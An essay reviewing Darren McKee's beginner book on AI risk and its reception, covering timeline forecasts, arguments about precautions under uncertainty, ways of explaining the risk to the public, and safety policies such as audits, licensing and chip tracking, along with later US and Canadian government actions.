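A better objection is that early work can be wasted if nobody knows what the problem will look like. Bayesian Investor recalls worrying, five years before the review, that programmers would need to build something like the Three Laws into AI systems before the systems could understand them. By 2025, AI models could understand the laws better than most people, although the reviewer still doubted whether companies could get the models to obey them. Work done in those five years on rules for machines that couldn't understand them would have been mostly wasted. The lead-time argument is therefore strongest for preparations that would be useful whatever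 form AI takes.

### Uncertainty about the precautions

Greenberg pointed out that people draw opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty. Some conclude that we should take precautions, while others conclude that those who demand massive precautions are claiming too much. McKee responded by asking whether you would rather be overprepared or underprepared.

A precaution is worth taking if its expected benefit is greater than its cost. If it reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%, it is worth spending up to 1% of what the catastrophe would cost, which is an enormous amount if the catastrophe would kill everyone. But if the precaution is equally likely to raise the chance to 6%, its expected benefit is zero. Bayesian Investor's review gives a possible example: stricter liability rules might slow American companies so much that countries with weaker legal systems develop the most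 powerful AI. Delay would also postpone AI's potential benefits. The review notes that even a 1% chance of AI adding centuries to human life could be worth a lot to someone who expects to die in a few years.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay Bates entered in a forecasting contest, comes closer to treating uncertainty as a reason for reassurance. Bates estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. The essay argues that averages mislead when we multiply several very uncertain probabilities, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

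This doesn't settle what to do. If there were ten equally likely worlds, nine with a 1% risk and one with a 50% risk, we would probably be in one of the safer ones, but the average risk would be 5.9%. Anyone who had to act before finding out which world they were in should use the average. Bates's argument does support trying to find out before adopting the most expensive precautions. It is also compatible with McKee's claim that a chance of a few percent deserves preparation. McKee's question about overpreparing is easy to answer for cheap measures that governments can reverse, but much harder for a long halt to AI development.

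### Forecasts since the book

Forecasters have changed their minds repeatedly since McKee's first interviews. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, says short timelines became popular in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but that opinion had moved back toward longer ones by the end of the year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, called the scenario a "work of fiction". According to Rodriguez, who later interviewed Kokotajlo for the same podcast as Wiblin, his median date for superintelligence was 2027 when the scenario came out and had since moved to 2029. He also thought there was a 10–20%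 chance of a long plateau. One reason for the change was a study suggesting that AI assistants might be making experienced programmers slower. In the subtitle of his *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo reminded readers that he had promised to update his timelines in both directions.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved its dates sharply earlier.

| Forecast made | Whose forecast | What it covers | Date or odds |
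|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | McKee, according to Bayesian Investor | Superintelligence, loosely defined | 10 years, later "10 or 30" |
| December 2023 | Metaculus, as McKee described it | AGI, weak or strong | 2030 or earlier |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | Median of 2027 |
| Later in 2025 | Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | Median of 2029 |
| June 2026 | Geoffrey Irving, according to Reed | Superintelligence | Could arrive within two to three years |
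| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation. No Metaculus figure for late 2026 has been found to complete the comparison. In spring 2025, the most likely date in Metaculus's AGI forecast was around the end of 2027, but the median was 2031, so two people could quote the same forecast and give dates more than three years apart.

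If the review reports McKee correctly, even the earlier of his two dates, about 2033, is several years later than the AI Futures Project now expects. It is too soon to say who is right. The new forecasts have better evidence than the opinions McKee had to piece together in 2023, because they are based mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. But Kokotajlo's dates have moved by years within months, which supports McKee's advice to plan for more than one date.

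The new dates also change the lead-time argument. If society needs 15 years and has only one or two, starting immediately won't be enough. People would have to find measures that work within months, or gain time by slowing AI down. McKee explains forecasts to beginners by comparing them to the weather, but unlike the weather, the pace of AI development depends on people's decisions. The AI Futures Project's date for replacing AI researchers assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but companies and governments can still choose one.

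## Explaining the risk to the public and what people can do

McKee told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that failures of imagination underlie many disagreements about AI. Someone who can't picture a disaster tends to conclude that it can't happen. He said most people would see the mistake if somebody pointed it out, but they rarely check themselves for it in daily life. The mistake is easier to make with AI because, unlike a fire or an asteroid, AI has no definite form to picture.

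He also thinks people struggle to feel how fast AI is changing, even after seeing the graphs. If some ability doubled every six months (an invented rate), it would grow from 1 to 1,024 in five years. Someone who saw it rise from 1 to 2 and expected the same gain every six months would predict 11.

Greenberg compared this to a village beside a lake that has never overflowed in living memory, so nobody prepares for a flood. Another of his examples is harder to explain by a lack of imagination. Someone who works on preventing pandemics had told him that interest and funding had already fallen a lot since COVID-19, even though people in 2023 could still easily imagine a pandemic. McKee blamed some mixture of human psychology and the incentives people face. If incentives are a large part of it, making AI risk easier to picture won't be enough to get people to act.

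### Writing for newcomers

In *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk*, McKee (2023) said there was no up-to-date book devoted to AI safety for readers new to the subject, including those with no science background. His book *Uncontrollable* therefore leaves out terms such as "orthogonality thesis", the claim that an AI's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. McKee explained ideas using things almost everyone has done, such as baking cookies or ordering pizza, and tested his drafts on acquaintances who knew nothing about AI safety. Each chapter ends with a short list of key messages.

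In one comparison, McKee contrasts you at four with you at 40. The child can't imagine what the adult will be able to do, so in a sense the adult is a superintelligence compared with the child. This conveys a gap in ability very well, but it gives no reason to expect danger, since the adult isn't in conflict with the child.

The most technical passage in McKee's book explains how image generators work. He included it because he thought that just telling readers "we don't really understand how things work" wouldn't get the idea across.

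McKee kept robots off the cover of his book, since an AI doesn't need a body to be dangerous. He and Greenberg had both noticed that the *Terminator* films lead some people to accept the risk and others to dismiss it as fiction. The cover and title are still alarming. McKee defended them by saying that even the heads of leading AI companies believe their product could lead to extinction. He also said the inside of the book is "more nuanced and cautious", but far more people will see the cover than read the book.

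A review in The Charlatan, Carleton University's student newspaper, opens with the cookies and calls the book a quick read even for people unfamiliar with AI. But it wrongly says that an artificial neural network "imitates the body"; such a network is a mathematical system loosely inspired by brain cells. The review quotes the book as giving a "10 percent chance" of human extinction and asks whether AI's benefits are worth it. The quotation is abridged, so it is unclear whether the estimate is McKee's own or one he took from experts. He had told Greenberg that people in public debate tend to pull numbers like this out of much more uncertain conversations.

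Other communicators recommend similar methods. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises people to start from common ground, speak plainly and stay grounded in reality. In episode 82 of For Humanity, Sherman discussed how to avoid scaring people away with Philip Trippenbach, a former journalist who now works on AI risk campaigns. Agreement among communicators doesn't establish that the methods work, and McKee's trials on newcomers, though informal, are a better kind of evidence.

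### Knowing you will lose without knowing how

Greenberg raised a dilemma about describing AI disasters. A detailed scenario probably won't happen as described, and critics can fairly say so, but people can't imagine what you mean if you stay abstract.

A story with five steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the one before, has only about a 17% chance of coming true. But refuting one story doesn't refute the rest. If there were 50 mutually exclusive routes to disaster, each with a 0.2% chance, the total chance of disaster would be 10%, even though a critic could correctly call each route very unlikely. Listing many routes proves little by itself, though, because anyone can invent 50 stories that have almost no chance of happening.

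McKee responded by offering different messages to different audiences. One short message he found useful was that he would lose to the best chess program, though nobody could say exactly how. He admitted that this doesn't fully satisfy everyone.

The chess analogy is a good reply to someone who thinks a threat isn't real until you can describe each step. But we are confident about chess because programs have beaten people in many games, and we have no such record for superintelligence. The rules of chess also make the players opponents, but McKee still has to show, as part of his case, that a superintelligence would oppose us. Chess players start with equal forces too, which matters because a grandmaster with plenty of time should beat the best program if the program starts without its queen. So the analogy is most persuasive if people have already given AI systems a lot of power, as McKee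 expects them to.

McKee's own book has no detailed scenario. He was disappointed by the one in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he found too much like science fiction. He wanted a scenario that started from real events and explored a range of outcomes. In comments collected on GreaterWrong, he suggested shortening theirs to leave room for explaining how Yudkowsky and Soares's policies would work. Shlegeris disagreed about the scenario, and in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* he called the book's first two parts, which include it, the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. A trial with ordinary readers would be better evidence than either opinion, because both men already know the subject and McKee has a competing book.

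### Present harms and extinction

McKee regretted that people often assume anyone worried about extinction doesn't care about present harms such as algorithmic bias or loss of privacy. He said that most people he meets care about both, and that he still buys bed nets to prevent malaria. Some research helps with both, because understanding how AI systems make decisions could reveal that a hiring tool is biased or that a model is deceiving its users.

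He suggested that each camp write down 5 to 15 policies it wants, and that the two then work together on any that appear on both lists. Independent audits would probably be on both, since auditors can test for bias as well as for dangerous abilities, but a ban on training more powerful models probably wouldn't. This approach would therefore tend to favour moderate measures, and it might leave out whatever either side considers most important.

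McKee conceded that in a broad sense every problem competes with every other. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published experiments with 10,800 people that tested whether AI's existential risk and its present harms compete for public concern. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it without making them less worried about present harms. This supports McKee on public concern, but the experiments didn't measure competition for research money or legislators' time.

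Consistently Candid spent more time on McKee's answers to common objections and on how a non-expert can navigate the online debate. His book has a section headed "Can't we just shut it off?", which he answers with the same comparison to the internet that he gave Greenberg. He also warned Greenberg that social media amplifies hostility between the camps, and that people usually express a wider range of concerns in a long conversation. He sensibly advised newcomers to listen to many people, but a newcomer who hears experts disagree still needs a way to choose between them. It helps to separate the experts' views on timelines from their views on danger, as McKee does.

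### What individuals can do

McKee said it can be hard for one person to have an impact, and that much of what people can do is persuade those with more influence. People can ask their representatives for safety policies, raise awareness, volunteer, donate or try to work in AI safety. The Charlatan lists similar advice from the book, with the Center for AI Safety as an example of where to donate. In his GreaterWrong comments, McKee quotes a passage saying that small groups currently make most of the decisions about superintelligence, and that if readers don't engage, "they will decide your future for you".

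McKee also gave Greenberg reasons for hope. Nobody has shown that the unsolved problems are unsolvable, and people are more likely to find solutions if they look for them. Greenberg doubted that regulation could prevent AGI or even detect that it was close. McKee replied that countries had cooperated before, and that trying would be worthwhile even with only a 10% chance of success.

That figure can mislead, because the value of an effort depends on how much it changes the chance of success. If there were a 10% chance of things working out whatever anyone did, trying would achieve nothing. But even a tiny change can matter a lot. Suppose a million campaigners together reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, each campaigner saves 80 lives on average. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the campaign helps, but a campaign that caused a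 backlash could increase the risk.

There is some evidence that contacting representatives works. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole reported in 2015 that phone calls from constituents to randomly chosen Michigan legislators raised a legislator's chance of supporting an anti-bullying bill by about 12 percentage points. AI regulation is a harder case because rich companies can lobby against it.

In Canada, McKee's home country, campaigners have at least gained access to politicians. ControlAI says its Canadian lead, Samuel Buteau, briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, which McKee advises, appeared before the House of Commons ethics committee in January 2026 (*Evidence*, 2026).

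Evidence that this changed policy is harder to find. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of the government's AI strategy task force says that only four of its 30 members focused on safety. In the strategy it published in June 2026, the government acknowledges public scepticism but concludes that Canadians need to trust in AI's promise, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Think Twice*.

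Many Americans are already worried about AI. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

The share of Americans concerned about AI in Pew's surveys rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by the summer of 2023, before McKee's book came out, and barely changed over the next two years. So books and podcasts like his don't seem to have increased the share of Americans who were worried in those two years. They may have changed what people worry about, but Pew's question wouldn't show this, because people who fear losing their jobs and people who fear extinction would give the same answer. If half the public is already concerned, campaigners may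 achieve more by helping those people contact their representatives than by trying to worry the other half.

### The policies McKee wants

McKee's proposals to Greenberg included audits, licensing, transparency, better security at AI companies and tracking of powerful chips. Audits let outsiders check a company's claims about its models. Licensing would require the company to get permission before it acts. Tracking chips would show governments who has enough computing power to train an advanced model, and better security would make it harder to steal a model and run it without its developer's safeguards.

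Bayesian Investor's review of McKee's book mentions several more of its policies, including labels on AI-generated content, stricter liability, and public money for alignment research. McKee presents them as part of a moonshot programme to develop safe, advanced AI within the decade. The reviewer thought they would make people perhaps 10% more careful without much changing the risky path they are on, and expected professional propagandists to ignore a labelling law. The reviewer also argued that the Apollo programme could rely on rocket scientists of proven ability, while alignment researchers disagree about which approaches are promising and McKee has no plan for deciding whom to trust. The reviewer reluctantly conceded that the leading safety plans aren't much better.

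In his GreaterWrong comments, McKee says he thought it strategically better to argue for safe AI innovation than for stopping AI altogether. He adds that strong enough safety requirements might slow or restrict development anyway. If no company could meet the requirements, his approach would halt development in practice.

Greenberg's worry that safety tests could miss a sudden jump in ability applies to most of these policies. McKee replied that companies should have to pass safety checks before training a model as well as before releasing it. He said they should also write down in advance what abilities they expect the model to have, much as scientists register a trial before running it. A company whose predictions were mostly right would gain some trust, while one whose predictions were completely wrong would get less freedom to train the next model.

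A regulator could score these predictions without understanding how the model works. Companies could cheat by predicting every ability they could think of, so the regulator should ask for probabilities and penalise false alarms as well as surprises. A more serious problem is that the scoring happens after training, so the regulator would learn that a model was far more capable than predicted only once it existed. A developer might also predict steady progress correctly for years and still fail to foresee a jump. McKee's proposal would be most useful if small surprises came first and led regulators to tighten the rules before a large one.

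### What governments have done since

McKee told Greenberg that governments were starting to act, and cited the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order told companies to notify the government when they trained models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of safety tests. This provided some of the transparency McKee wanted, although companies didn't need permission to train or release a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. A law would have been harder to undo, which is a reason for people who follow McKee's advice to ask their representatives for legislation.

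Trump's administration later moved closer to licensing than Biden's had. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This showed that the government can keep a model off the market, but McKee wanted a check before training, and the framework would only give the government access before release.

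His proposal for audits has also made progress. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

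### The emergency-medicine interview

In SGEM's *Machines* (January 2026), the host asked McKee for his top two or three recommendations each for institutions and individuals, giving transparency, evaluation and guardrails as examples for institutions. These examples resemble McKee's advice from 2023, but the questions follow the chapters of his book, so the resemblance doesn't show that he still held the same views. The episode has no published transcript of his answers. His GreaterWrong comments on Yudkowsky and Soares's book are better evidence that his views hadn't changed, because he was still defending safe innovation there two years after his own book came out.

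The host also asked which three questions an emergency department should ask before adopting an AI tool for triage, documentation or imaging. One could come from McKee's 2023 idea of scoring predictions, though he may not have given it as an answer. A hospital could ask the seller of a triage tool to predict how many urgent cases the tool would miss among the hospital's own patients. Staff could then run the tool for a month without letting it affect care, and compare the number of misses with the prediction. This avoids the main weakness of McKee's proposal for advanced models, because the hospital would learn how far off the prediction was before any patient depended on the tool.
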